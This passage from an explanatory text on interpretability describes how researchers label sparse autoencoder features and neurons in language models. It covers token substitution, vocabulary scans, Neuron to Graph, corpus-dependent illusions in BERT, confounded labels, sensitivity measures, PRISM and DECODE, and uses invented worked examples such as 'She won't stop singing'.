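The shortest sufficient context starts at the largest $s$ that meets this condition. The cut-off of one half is a convention, and a stricter one would keep more words.

A *vocabulary scan* is an exhaustive form of substitution. The researcher fixes every token except one (the fixed tokens are the *frame*), tries every token in the vocabulary in the open slot, and records the feature's activation at $t$ each time. If the slot is at $t$, the scan shows which tokens the feature is active on in that frame. If the slot comes earlier, the scan shows which tokens in that slot allow the feature to be active at $t$.

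### How many runs it takes

The table is for a ten-token sentence with the feature active on the last token, and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the size of Gemma 2's. Each different text counts as one run.

| What the researcher does | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| Measure the original sentence | 1 |
| Mask each token in turn | 10 |
| Delete each token before the last | 9 |
| Try every shorter context | 9 |
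| Scan one slot | 255,999 |
| Scan each of the ten slots separately | 2,559,990 |
| Scan every pair of tokens in two chosen slots | about 65.5 billion |

Masking, deletion and shortening take 28 runs, or 29 with the original sentence, so a researcher can do them for one feature almost instantly. Scanning one slot is still manageable because the texts are short and the model can process many at once. Scanning all ten slots takes about 25.6 million tokens, more than the 10 million that Paulo and colleagues used to collect passages for all their features. Scanning pairs of slots would take far too many runs, although some features may respond only to a combination of tokens.

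A scan takes less compute when the slot is near the end of the sentence. The words before the slot are the same in every run, and their hidden states don't depend on what follows, so the researcher can compute them once and reuse them. With the slot at the end, each candidate requires only one new hidden state per layer. Researchers studying several features can also use the same scan for all of them.

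Another way to save runs is to estimate the effects first. The model represents each token $v$ at its input as a vector $e_v$, called an embedding. The gradient of the activation with respect to the embedding at position $k$ shows how a small change in that vector would alter the activation. This gives an approximate effect for every possible replacement:

$$\Delta_k(v) \approx (e_v - e_{x_k}) \cdot \nabla_{e_{x_k}}\, a_t(x)$$

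One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for all ten positions. The estimates are rough because gradients are accurate only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. Researchers therefore run the model on the most promising candidates to get real activations. The estimate also fails if the feature is inactive on the starting text, because a small change there normally leaves the activation at zero.

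Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, used gradient-guided replacement on 205 SAE features from a Gemma and a Llama model. They wanted fluent text that activates each feature strongly, so their search also penalised text to which the model assigned low probability. They point out that a search that changes one token at a time can get stuck when only changing several tokens together would improve the text, so they had other language models propose larger edits. A search like this can find strong triggers with little compute, but labelling a feature also requires knowing which tokens don't activate it, which a scan shows.

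### "She won't stop singing"

Suppose the researcher is studying the feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", but doesn't yet know what activates it. The sentence "She won't stop singing" has five tokens: "She", "won", "'t", "stop" and "singing". The feature's activation at "stop" is 7.0. All the activations in this example are invented.

| Original token | Activation when masked | Fraction lost | Replacement | Activation with replacement | Effect |
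|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 6.9 | 0.01 | They | 7.1 | +0.1 |
| won | 1.4 | 0.80 | don | 6.8 | −0.2 |
| won | 1.4 | 0.80 | can | 0 | −7.0 |
| 't | 0.7 | 0.90 | the | 0 | −7.0 |
| stop | 0 | 1.00 | wait | 0 | −7.0 |
| singing | 7.0 | 0 | crying | 7.0 | 0 |

Masking "She" removes only about 1% of the activation, and replacing it with "They" leaves the activation about the same, so the label doesn't need to mention the subject.

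Masking "won" removes 80% of the activation, and the replacements show why. "She don't stop" is not standard English but keeps almost all of the activation, while the grammatical "She can't stop" has none. The feature therefore depends on which contraction comes before "stop", not on whether the sentence is grammatical. The result for "She can't stop" also counts against the label "stop after a negative contraction", which fitted all five top passages in the corpus example. The researcher can write this test sentence directly instead of searching the corpus for "can't stop", as in that example.

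Masking "'t" removes 90% of the feature's activation. Replacing "'t" with "the" gives "She won the stop", where "won" is the past tense of "win", and the feature does not activate.

Changing "stop" changes the active token itself. "She won't wait" gives zero activation, so the contraction alone doesn't activate the feature at the next token. The researcher could try "quit" and "halt" to find out whether other words for stopping activate it.

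Replacing "singing" with any other word has no effect on the activation at "stop", because the hidden state there doesn't depend on later tokens. The result therefore can't show whether singing matters, but it is a useful check on the setup. If the activation had changed by more than rounding error, the researcher might have read the wrong position or changed how the text divides into tokens. Taking the highest activation anywhere in the sentence could also produce a false effect, because a new last word might activate the feature itself. To learn whether singing matters, the researcher would have to mention it before "stop", as in "She loves singing and won't stop".

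The fractions lost add up to 2.71, not 1, so they aren't shares of the activation. The feature needs "won", "'t" and "stop" together, and taking away any one of them removes most of the activation.

Shortening the context gives a consistent result. Suppose the feature's activation is 0 on "stop" alone, 0.9 on "'t stop", and 6.5 on "won't stop". The shortest sufficient context is then "won't stop", because it is the first to reach half of 7.0.

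The original sentence, five masks, six replacements and three shortened contexts make fifteen runs. They support the label "stop after don't or won't", at least in this sentence, but the researcher has tried only three contractions. A vocabulary scan of the frame "She ___'t stop" would test every token that can fill the blank, including capitalised forms and misspellings the researcher might not think of. But the scan covers only the chosen slot and frame, so it couldn't test "She will never stop", which has no "'t".

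Changing one token can also have effects at later tokens. One example uses OpenAI's GPT-2 small and the sentence "John and Mary were at the restaurant. John gave a glass of water to". Changing "Mary" to "Max" makes a minimal pair because both names are single tokens and both sentences have 16 tokens. In an SAE for layer 1, the active features differed only at the position of the name. By layer 12, information about the name had also reached the final "to", where the model predicts who gets the water. A researcher who looked only at the name's position would miss any deep-layer features that respond to the name at the end of the sentence.

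### Neuron to Graph

Foote and colleagues automated this kind of experiment in 2023, for ordinary neurons rather than SAE features. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) gives the fullest description of their method, N2G. Their model had six layers of 3,072 neurons each. Its activation function, SoLU, makes single neurons easier to interpret by discouraging many neurons in a layer from being active at once. For each neuron, they had the 20 passages from the training data with the highest activations, each 1,024 tokens long. They gave the method ten and kept ten for testing. They therefore started from top-activating examples, but then ran experiments on each passage separately.

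The program first prunes a passage. It finds the token where the feature is most active, discards everything after it, and looks for the shortest preceding context that keeps at least half of the activation. For "She won't stop singing", it would return "won't stop" if the feature is most active on "stop".

Next, it masks each remaining token and calculates the importance. In *N2G*, Foote and colleagues found that an importance threshold of 0.75 worked well. By that standard, "won" and "'t" in the invented example would both count as important. (The formula printed in *Neuron to Graph* has the fraction upside down. It would give −9 when the activation falls from 7.0 to 0.7, where the description in words requires 0.9.)

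The program then hides one important token at a time and uses DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict likely substitutes from the words on both sides. It runs the original model on each new text and keeps the texts that activate the feature at least half as strongly as the pruned text does. For example, it would keep "don't stop" but discard "can't stop".

Finally, it combines the surviving texts in a graph. Each path starts at the active token and runs backwards through the context required for activation. Tokens below the importance threshold become wildcards that match anything. For the "stop" feature, the graph would run from "stop" back to "'t", and from there to either "won" or "don". Each complete path stores an activation as a fraction of the neuron's maximum. To predict the neuron's activation on new text, the program looks for each token at the start of the graph and checks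 whether the tokens before it match a path.

A computer can use a graph like this as a label and apply it exactly, without another language model to interpret it. Foote and colleagues compared the graph's predictions with those of two simpler methods built from the same ten passages. The first predicted activation on any token that had activated the neuron in those passages, whatever the context. The second also required the same five preceding tokens. A token counted as active if the neuron's activation on it reached half of the neuron's maximum.

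| Method | Layer 0 precision | Layer 0 recall | Layer 5 precision | Layer 5 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron to Graph | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Active token only | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Token and exact context | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

The token-only method has the same flaw as the label "the word stop", and the exact-context method misses most of the places where the neuron is active. In the experiments on single passages, the graphs were a useful compromise between the two in the first layer, where they missed only 16% of the strong activations. But in the last layer, well over half of their positive predictions were wrong. All the test passages were top examples, so the figures don't cover text on which the neuron is only weakly active.

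Shortening the context partly explained the decline. On average, across 100 neurons per layer, neurons in later layers needed much more preceding text to reach the same share of their activation. One neuron in layer 4 needed both the phrase "category: reptiles" and the token "idae", as in "Gekkonidae", the scientific name for a family of geckos, though the distance between them could vary. As the researchers removed tokens from the start of the text, the activation changed sharply when they removed an important one.

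The graphs also helped people notice patterns. One neuron's graph had three disconnected parts, for a Dutch phrase, an English phrase and a Swedish one, which made its separate behaviours easy to see. Another neuron was active on unrelated tokens if they belonged to a sequence that had appeared before, like "ab" in "ab...ab". The researchers found it by searching for graphs with the same token among the active tokens and in the context. A person still had to recognise the rule, because the graph could only list specific tokens and couldn't represent "any repeated sequence".

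Building a graph for every neuron in the model took about 48 hours on one modest graphics processor. At the time, the method needed relatively little compute to produce labels whose precision a program could measure, so OpenAI researchers tried it on SAEs.

### N2G on sparse autoencoder features

In 2024, Gao and colleagues wanted to know whether their SAE features had simple explanations with high precision and high recall. Measuring precision by having GPT-4 simulate the activations was extremely expensive, so they used an improved version of N2G.

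They began with up to 16 randomly chosen texts that activated the feature, whereas Foote and colleagues had used only top examples. For each text, they found the shortest ending that still activated the feature at half strength or more. They replaced each token in that ending with padding to see whether any token would work in its position. They also added a padding token at the beginning to see whether the feature depended on absolute position, such as being the third token of a text. This produced a collection of short token sequences with wildcards. They measured recall on another 16 texts that activated the feature.

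Results varied widely between features. The sequences for one feature had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so they were almost always right but missed nearly half of the texts that activated the feature. For another, precision was 0.06 and recall 0.05. A feature with scores this low could still be meaningful, because no short list of token sequences would capture a feature for sarcasm or legal argument. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that N2G captures only very simple patterns.

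The method was more useful for comparing SAEs. Features were generally easier to describe in SAEs that had more features in total and fewer active at once. The sequences' recall was over 1.5 times as high for TopK SAEs as for ReLU SAEs of the same size and similar sparsity, though their precision was slightly lower. Gao and colleagues took this as evidence that TopK features have fewer spurious activations.

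They also replaced the real activations in GPT-2 small with the ones the token sequences predicted, and measured how well the model still predicted text. The sequences explained more of the model's performance than a description based only on pairs of adjacent tokens, so they captured something the model uses, even though they matched many individual features poorly.

### Scanning the vocabulary

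N2G tries only substitutes to which a helper model assigns high probability. This reduces the number of runs but excludes strange tokens, which sometimes activate a feature most. DAFI, a 2026 system by Liu and colleagues in which a language model agent chooses the experiments to run, avoids this restriction.

One of the agent's tools is a vocabulary scan, which runs all of Gemma 2 2B's 256,000 tokens except six special ones, or 255,994 candidates. In the default frame, each text is a beginning-of-text marker followed by one candidate, so the scan shows how the feature responds to each token almost by itself. The agent uses the tokens that activate the feature to write a label that states what it excludes. It then tests the label on prompts that should activate the feature and on near misses that shouldn't.

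If the first scan shows little, the agent can put other words in the frame. It can try the new frame on a random sample of the vocabulary or a short list of candidates before running a full scan. In a run on 100 features, it requested further scans for only five, all in layer 18. Of these 29 follow-up scans, five covered the full vocabulary, 18 covered random samples and six covered short lists.

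Labels that started from corpus examples scored slightly higher overall. In two cases, however, the scans found active tokens missing from the available examples. In a third case, the agent found active tokens only after it changed the frame.

Most of the 45 starting examples from Neuronpedia for feature 1830 in layer 18 contained the English word "the". The scan found 22 tokens that activated the feature, none of which appeared in those examples. They included the Italian words "Nei" (21.75), "Nella" (17.75) and "Nel" (15.25), which all mean "in the". Related French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew forms also activated the feature. The most specific label the agent tested was Italian prepositional articles such as "nel", "nella", "nei" and "nelle". Every prompt written to fit this label activated the feature, and no near miss did.

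The label is incomplete despite the perfect result. The highest activations reported from the scan were for "InThe" (40.25) and "inthe" (29.00), which are not Italian. The label also leaves out the examples with "the". The scan results suggest a possible explanation for all three groups, which is that the feature responds to the meaning "in the", usually two tokens in English but one in Italian. The feature would then be active on "the" when "in" comes before it. Liu and colleagues don't report testing this, but it would take only a substitution, such as changing "in the" to "of the".

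Feature 8800 in layer 6 responded to "endforeach", a keyword that closes a loop in the programming language PHP. In an earlier run, Liu and colleagues scanned the vocabulary in six frames, and "endforeach" had the highest activation in five and the second highest in the other, with values from 23.4 to 32.5. The response therefore didn't depend on one particular frame. The keyword was missing from the Neuronpedia examples, although it may well occur in the corpus behind them. The scan alone doesn't show whether the feature is about this keyword, about the ends of loops or about PHP in general.

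For feature 3450 in layer 18, all 255,994 tokens in the default scan gave zero activation. That result alone provided no evidence for a label, and a researcher might have concluded that the feature was dead. The agent then put "Despite" before the slot and tried 50,000 random tokens, four of which activated the feature. When it scanned the full vocabulary in the new frame, it found 39 tokens that did.

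| Frame | Tokens tried | Active tokens | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token alone | 255,994 | 0 | 0 |
| "Despite" and a random token | 50,000 | 4 | 7.75 |
| "Despite" and any token | 255,994 | 39 | 9.75 |

The two full scans differ only in the word "Despite", so its presence must account for the difference between 0 and 39 active tokens. The feature responded most strongly to "soundness" (9.75) and "flawless" (9.06), while "manageable" and "reassurance" both reached 6.75. These words suggest a label such as "a good quality after 'Despite'", which a writer mentions before explaining why it wasn't enough. Liu and colleagues treat the meaning of the pattern as a hypothesis that still needs testing. One test is to scan again with "Although" or "Because of" in place of "Despite", since the feature might respond to any word that introduces a contrast, or to any preposition before a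 good quality.

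## What the most activating prompts can hide

In the multi-prompt method, the researcher finds a property that the top-activating passages share and infers that the feature responds to it. But the five passages for the invented "stop" feature fitted three different labels, even though the feature was simple.

Inferring a feature's label from its most activating prompts can fail for at least four reasons. Two properties may occur together so regularly in those prompts that we can't tell which one activates the feature. The prompts that activate the feature most strongly may differ from those that activate it more weakly. The feature may respond to several unrelated things, so a single label has to omit some of them or be vague. The prompts also come from one corpus, and prompts from another might have suggested a different label.

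### A different corpus, a different label

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) first clearly showed that a label can depend on the corpus. Unlike GPT, Google's language model BERT reads the words on both sides of each token. It puts a special token at the start of every sentence, and the researchers used that token's hidden state in the last layer to represent the sentence. They treated each of the hidden state's 768 numbers as a neuron.

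Neuron 221, the first neuron examined, responded most strongly to a different kind of sentence in each of three corpora. In 164,246 questions from Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Each corpus on its own suggests a tidy label, but a researcher could not have used that label to predict the top sentences in the other two.

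To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, the researchers used 624,712 sentences from four corpora. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern within each set. Some sets were the top ten sentences for a neuron, some were the top ten for a random direction (a random weighting of all 768 numbers), and the rest were ten random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus each set came from but not which kind of set it was.

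| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Sentences fitting the pattern, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

A neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four corpora, though the sample was small, with only five to eight neuron sets per corpus. The top sentences for a random direction, which is a random weighting of 768 numbers, shared a pattern as often as a neuron's did. This result is hard to dismiss even with a small sample, because a random direction isn't expected to represent a concept. A pattern in the top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that a unit represents anything.

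Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. The four corpora occupy different regions of BERT's hidden-state space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction lie in a different region for each corpus. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the top ten sentences from a corpus are often neighbours and tend to share a theme whichever direction the researcher picks. Annotators can also see patterns that aren't there.

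Some directions had a more stable meaning. The researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. It did for 27.0% of neuron–word pairs in the novels and 22.7% in the Wikipedia passages, but for only 7.4% in both. They recommend testing any label on several datasets.

An SAE feature should be less prone to this illusion than a BERT neuron. The neuron has a value on every sentence, so every corpus has ten most activating sentences, even one with nothing relevant in it. An SAE feature is zero on most text, and often zero throughout a corpus that lacks its trigger. Researchers also tend to use large, mixed collections of web text, which cover far more than Quora questions or novels do.

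But missing text remains a problem for SAE features, as the Italian words for feature 1830 and the PHP keyword for feature 8800 showed. Using more corpora shrinks these gaps but can't close them, because a corpus contains only text that people have written and someone has collected.

### A word and the topic it comes with

A bigger corpus helps little when two properties nearly always occur together. For example, a small experiment in 2026 applied two labelling methods to feature 62551 in an SAE for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Both methods started from the same five top-activating passages, but they produced labels with almost nothing in common.

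One method showed the passages to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which labelled the feature as parts of the word "Redbubble", or common function words in instructions about Redbubble, a website that prints people's designs on products. The other method used an experimental tool to translate Gemma's hidden states on those passages into English, then had Claude summarise the translations. The resulting label was product listings and selling guides in e-commerce.

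The top three passages fit both labels because all three mention Redbubble and are about making money or running a shop there. The invented sentences below show what it would take to tell the two labels apart.

| Text | Names Redbubble | Selling guide | Expected from the "Redbubble" label | Expected from the "selling guide" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to open a successful Redbubble shop | yes | yes | active | active |
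| How to open a successful Etsy shop | no | yes | inactive | active |
| My cousin's shirt came from a Redbubble shop | yes | no | active | inactive |
| My cousin's shirt came from a charity shop | no | no | inactive | inactive |

Only the two middle rows can distinguish between the labels. A corpus might have few texts like them, but a researcher can make the second row from the first by changing one name. The researcher should read the activation at "shop", since replacing the name removes any activation on the name itself. If the feature is active at "shop" after "Redbubble" but not after "Etsy", the name matters. If the activation stays the same, the selling guide is the better explanation. The experiment did not include this test.

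The substitution would show which of the two labels is better, but not whether either is right. The fourth passage seems to come from a honey shop's FAQ page, which fits only the selling label. Neither label covers the seventh passage, a release note about a bug fix, or the eighth, an article about Veerappan, an Indian bandit.

The problem is worse when one property includes the other. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which introduces a language model trained to write labels, gives two examples. Neuronpedia labelled feature 31936 as third-person singular verbs, but it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Neuronpedia labelled feature 1943 as web development instructions, but it responds to code in the programming language Dart. Texts written to fit the Neuronpedia labels did not activate the features, while texts written to fit the new label for the Dart feature activated it strongly.

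These two examples illustrate the new model's strengths, so they can't be used to estimate how common such errors are. But they show why more activating passages can't always help. "Hates" in a film title is always a third-person singular verb, so every passage that activates the feature will also fit the broader label. Only a passage that doesn't activate the feature, such as one with "She walks to work", can rule that label out.

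A confound can matter even more for abstract labels. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, studied features that seem to represent reasoning. Text in which a model reasons step by step is likely to contain certain stock phrases, and a feature may respond to the phrases alone. The researchers argue that sparsity encourages this, because one feature can easily capture a few fixed words, whereas reasoning takes many forms. They tested the features by inserting the tokens associated with them into text without reasoning, and by having a language model write counterexamples.

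The counterexamples included both texts without reasoning that activated the feature and texts with reasoning that did not. The project's ICML paper, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, describes altered versions of top-activating reasoning texts that suppressed the feature. A person who read only the top passages would have seen reasoning in all of them. The paper concludes that, in the settings studied, SAEs can favour simple cues that occur alongside reasoning.

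Defenders of the multi-prompt method can reply that labels can also be tested on passages where the feature is inactive. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) find and test labels on close negatives, which are inactive sentences similar to the active ones. For feature 62551, a close negative could be an Etsy guide on which the feature is inactive, where the selling label would wrongly predict activation. They report that existing labels tend to be too broad and that their close negatives exposed biases in existing methods.

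This is an improvement and needs no hand-written text, but it depends on the corpus containing the deciding sentence and on how the search measures similarity. A search that compares meanings will find many other selling guides but may miss a sentence that shares only the word "Redbubble". Close negatives also can't show that a label is too narrow.

### What the top of the ranking leaves out

A feature that is active on one token in 10,000 will be active about 1,000 times in a corpus of 10 million tokens. If each of its 20 most activating passages has one active token, they cover 2% of its activations. Sampling passages from the whole range of activation strengths is the obvious fix, though it raised typical scores only a little in Paulo and colleagues' comparison.

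The result of the experiment that included the Redbubble feature seems more alarming. The experiment covered 40 randomly chosen features from one SAE. Three methods each labelled every feature from its top five passages, and another language model tested the labels on the passages ranked 6 to 15. All three methods averaged close to chance on detection and fuzzing. On the embedding test, about 40% of the labels were closer to the inactive passages than to the active ones.

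The experiment's author later called the split between the top five passages and the next ten inadequate, and suspected that either the labels or the tests were "somewhat broken". If a feature is active thousands of times, the passages ranked 6 to 15 are still near the top, so labelling from only the highest activations can't easily explain scores this low. Paulo and colleagues got scores well above chance with more passages per feature and a much larger sample of features. The low scores for the 40 features are more a reason to check the tests than to give up on labels from top passages.

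Sampling from the whole range still shows only passages on which the feature is active. It can't show similar passages on which the feature stays silent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for those directly. For each feature, they took 15 activating passages, ten from the top and five sampled with a preference for stronger activations. They showed these to GPT-4.1-mini, without any label, and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. They then ran the new texts through the model and the SAE:

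$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\#\{\text{new texts on which the feature is active}\}}{\#\{\text{new texts}\}}$$

"Sensitivity" usually means recall, but here the measure is closer to precision, specifically the precision a label would have if it described the 15 passages perfectly. In early trials, the researchers also gave GPT-4.1-mini an automatically written label, and the new texts then activated the feature less often. They suspect the passages alone were a better guide because the labels were sometimes too general.

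Their main test used an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of the features they could test, 1,347 had a very high automated interpretability score, at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. So about 6% of the features that looked easiest to interpret did not activate on at least half of the new texts that resembled their examples.

To check whether the new texts were simply bad imitations, people compared 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's real examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the real examples, and only one unrelated. Real activating passages got the top rating 83% of the time. The failures therefore seem to be due mostly to the features rather than to bad imitation, though a human reader might miss a small difference in wording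 that affects the model.

Sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 in those with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Smaller SAEs of seven designs showed the same trend. One known cause of low sensitivity is *feature absorption*. Because of sparsity, a general feature for mathematics may stay at zero on a passage about algebra if a more specific algebra feature is active there. The label "mathematics" then fits every top passage, and a researcher who reads only those passages doesn't see the algebra passages that the feature missed.

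The figures also support the multi-prompt method. About 94% of the 1,347 features were active on more than half of the new texts, so what the top passages share is usually a fair guide to similar text. But the researchers kept a feature only if it had 15 activating passages in a sample of 2 million tokens and at least 90% of those passages still activated it when cut to about ten tokens on either side. In the largest SAEs, 79% of features failed these conditions. The remaining features were common and needed little context, so top passages should work best for them.

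Low sensitivity shows that the apparent pattern is missing something, but not what. The next step would be to take a new text that failed to activate the feature and one that activated it, and change one into the other a few tokens at a time. Tian and colleagues suggest using their texts to study the boundary between activating and non-activating inputs.

### Several meanings under one label

A feature may respond to more than one thing. Suppose its activation reaches 9 on recipes and 5 on court rulings. Its top 20 passages could all be recipes, so the label would leave out the rulings. If a wider sample includes both, the explainer might drop one of them or write a label as vague as "formal instructions".

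Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, write several labels for each feature. Their method, PRISM, has three steps:

1. Run a web corpus through the model in excerpts of 512 tokens, calculate the feature's average activation over each excerpt, and take 1,000 excerpts spread across the top 1%.
2. Turn each excerpt into a vector of meaning, and sort the vectors into five clusters with the k-means algorithm.
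3. Show a language model the 20 excerpts with the highest average activations in each cluster, with the most active tokens marked, and ask for a short label.

The result is five labels per feature. If the labels are similar, the feature probably has one meaning, and if they are very different, it may have several. For example, earlier researchers had described a neuron in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM's labels for it included quantities, time periods and indefinite articles. These look like different meanings, but "a" and "three" both come before things a writer is counting, so they might still share one pattern.

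To test a label, the researchers had a language model write ten texts that fit it and compared them with 1,000 random texts. They took every pair of one random text and one fitting text, with average activations $a$ and $b$, and counted how often the fitting text had the higher activation:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\#\{(a, b) : a < b\}}{\#\{(a, b)\}}$$

A score of 1 means that every fitting text activated the unit more than every random text, and an uninformative label scores about 0.5. In the table, Gemma Scope is Google's published set of SAEs for Gemma 2.

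| Labels | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 Small SAE features | Gemma Scope SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label from the top five passages | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Best other method | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| PRISM, average of the five labels | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| PRISM, best of the five labels | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

For neurons, the best PRISM label scored far higher than the labels from other methods. But PRISM produced five labels for each neuron and the other methods produced one, so some of that lead would appear even if the extra labels were only varied guesses. Using the average score of the PRISM labels instead removes this advantage and most of the lead. However, averaging penalizes PRISM on units with one strong meaning, because weak labels from the remaining clusters lower the score.

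PRISM improved the labels of SAE features little or not at all. On Gemma Scope, Neuronpedia's single labels scored 0.62 and the best PRISM labels 0.54, although the confidence intervals overlap. This may be because SAE features have fewer meanings to separate, as researchers intend when they train SAEs. Kopf and colleagues draw a less favourable conclusion, that neurons gave more reliable interpretations than SAE features did.

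PRISM ranks excerpts by their average activation, which may also put SAE features at a disadvantage. An excerpt with one token at 8 and the other 511 at zero averages about 0.016. An excerpt with 100 tokens at 0.1 and the rest at zero averages about 0.020 and ranks higher. For a feature that is strongly active on a single token, like the "stop" feature, the average could favour the wrong excerpts.

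Clustering also requires choosing how many clusters to use. In Kopf and colleagues' tests, using more clusters made the best label better but the average label worse, because it split some coherent patterns. The clusters also depend on the meaning of the whole excerpt, so passages for the "stop" feature might split into parenting, computers and trains, even though the feature has one trigger that appears in all three. The explainer may pick out "won't stop", which is marked in every cluster, but it receives each cluster separately and could easily produce one label about babies and another about laptops.

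Others have kept a single label and made it more complex. Besides close negatives, Ma and colleagues proposed labels with separate components and a tree-based search that revises a label over several rounds. Both improved the labels. Han and colleagues combine the two methods by using top passages to find possible meanings and new texts to check them, but this can still miss a meaning that never appears in the top passages.

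### How common the failures are

Most of these examples come from researchers who were looking for failures. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how often each kind of failure occurs in one whole SAE, with 16,384 features for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, they collected labels from three language models and 20 activating passages, five from each quarter of the activation range. The passages weren't only top examples, so wider sampling had not fixed any failures that remained.

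Three interpretability experts sorted the features into five categories. *Missed syntax* means the labels left out a surface pattern in the text, such as a shared prefix. *Missed context* means the labels left out a shared topic or tone. *Noisy activation* means the passages had no coherent pattern. *Incoherent splitting* means two features divided one concept at an arbitrary point. The remaining features were *well explained*.

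Each expert judged between 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier trained on those judgements sorted the rest.

| Category | First expert | Second expert | Third expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Missed syntax | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Incoherent splitting | 57 | 18 | 42 |

If these figures are right, close to half of the features have adequate labels, and most of the others lack good labels because they have no pattern to describe. A better explainer or a better choice of passages wouldn't help much with those.

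But the classifier's judgements were poor. Kim and colleagues compared them with a reference set of 233 features, which one of them had labelled with suggestions from Claude Opus 4.8. They measured agreement with the macro-F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each category, then averages across categories, with a maximum of 1. The experts' judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's only 0.23 to 0.29. The experts also classed 18% to 24% of the features they judged by hand as noisy, compared with 43% to 46% in the full set. Neither share is a good estimate for the SAE, since the system picked features for the experts that would help to train the classifier.

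The category of noisy features may also be too wide. The experts called a feature noisy when they could see no pattern in 20 passages, but such a feature could mix several meanings. Kim and colleagues accept that features with mixed meanings may need their own category, and that features easier to describe by their effect on the output may need another.

The evidence about automated scores is stronger. When the researchers sorted the features by score alone, they identified only 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and counted 58% of them as well explained. The experts, with their classifiers, identified 67% to 87% of the noisy features. A label can therefore score well on the usual measures even when a person can see nothing in common among the feature's passages.

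In the clearest case, feature 13143 was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", while feature 13256 was active on "state". Taken separately, each feature's label matched its passages. An expert noticed the exception only by reading the two sets of passages side by side. Someone who suspected it could have checked by replacing "station" with "state" in one sentence.

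The system could not make that change because its examples were fixed. One of the experts asked for a way to enter new text and see whether the feature activated.

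## Whether a result from one sentence holds in other text

When a researcher changes one token in a sentence and a feature's activation falls, the change caused the fall in that sentence, but the feature's label has to hold for other text too.

One sentence is enough to refute a label, as "She can't stop" did for "stop after a negative contraction", but confirming a label takes more than one. Replacing "stop" with "wait" in "She won't stop" drops the activation from 7 to 0. This doesn't show that the feature responds to "stop" alone, because the drop may depend just as much on "won't".

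### Token effects, frame effects and interactions

Suppose a researcher puts several tokens into the same slot of several frames and records $a(v, f)$, the activation for token $v$ in frame $f$. Statisticians would split each number in the resulting table into four parts:

$$a(v,f) = \mu + \alpha_v + \beta_f + \gamma_{vf}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the whole table. The token effect $\alpha_v$ is the token's average across the frames minus $\mu$, and the frame effect $\beta_f$ is the frame's average across the tokens minus $\mu$. The interaction $\gamma_{vf}$ is the rest of the activation, which is specific to this token in this frame.

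The table below does this for the "stop" feature, with new and rounder invented activations.

| Token in the slot | The dogs won't ___ | The dogs had to ___ | The dogs can't ___ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| leave | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The overall average activation is 1, the token effect of "stop" is 2, and the effect of the "won't" frame is 2. Adding these gives a predicted activation of 5 for "The dogs won't stop". The actual activation is 9, so the interaction is 4.

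If the researcher has only the "won't" frame, replacing "stop" with "wait" lowers the activation by 9. In terms of the four parts, that change is

$$a(\text{wait}, f) - a(\text{stop}, f) = (\alpha_{\text{wait}} - \alpha_{\text{stop}}) + (\gamma_{\text{wait},f} - \gamma_{\text{stop},f}) = -3 - 6$$

Holding the sentence fixed helps because it cancels the average and the frame effect. The interaction remains, and here it accounts for two thirds of the change.

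A different feature might be active on every "stop", whatever comes before it. Its top row would be 9, 9, 9, and its other rows would be zero. The same replacement would again lower the activation by 9, but the whole drop would be a token effect. Both features give 9, 0 and 0 in the "won't" frame, so no analysis of that frame alone can tell them apart, but running "The dogs had to stop" once would.

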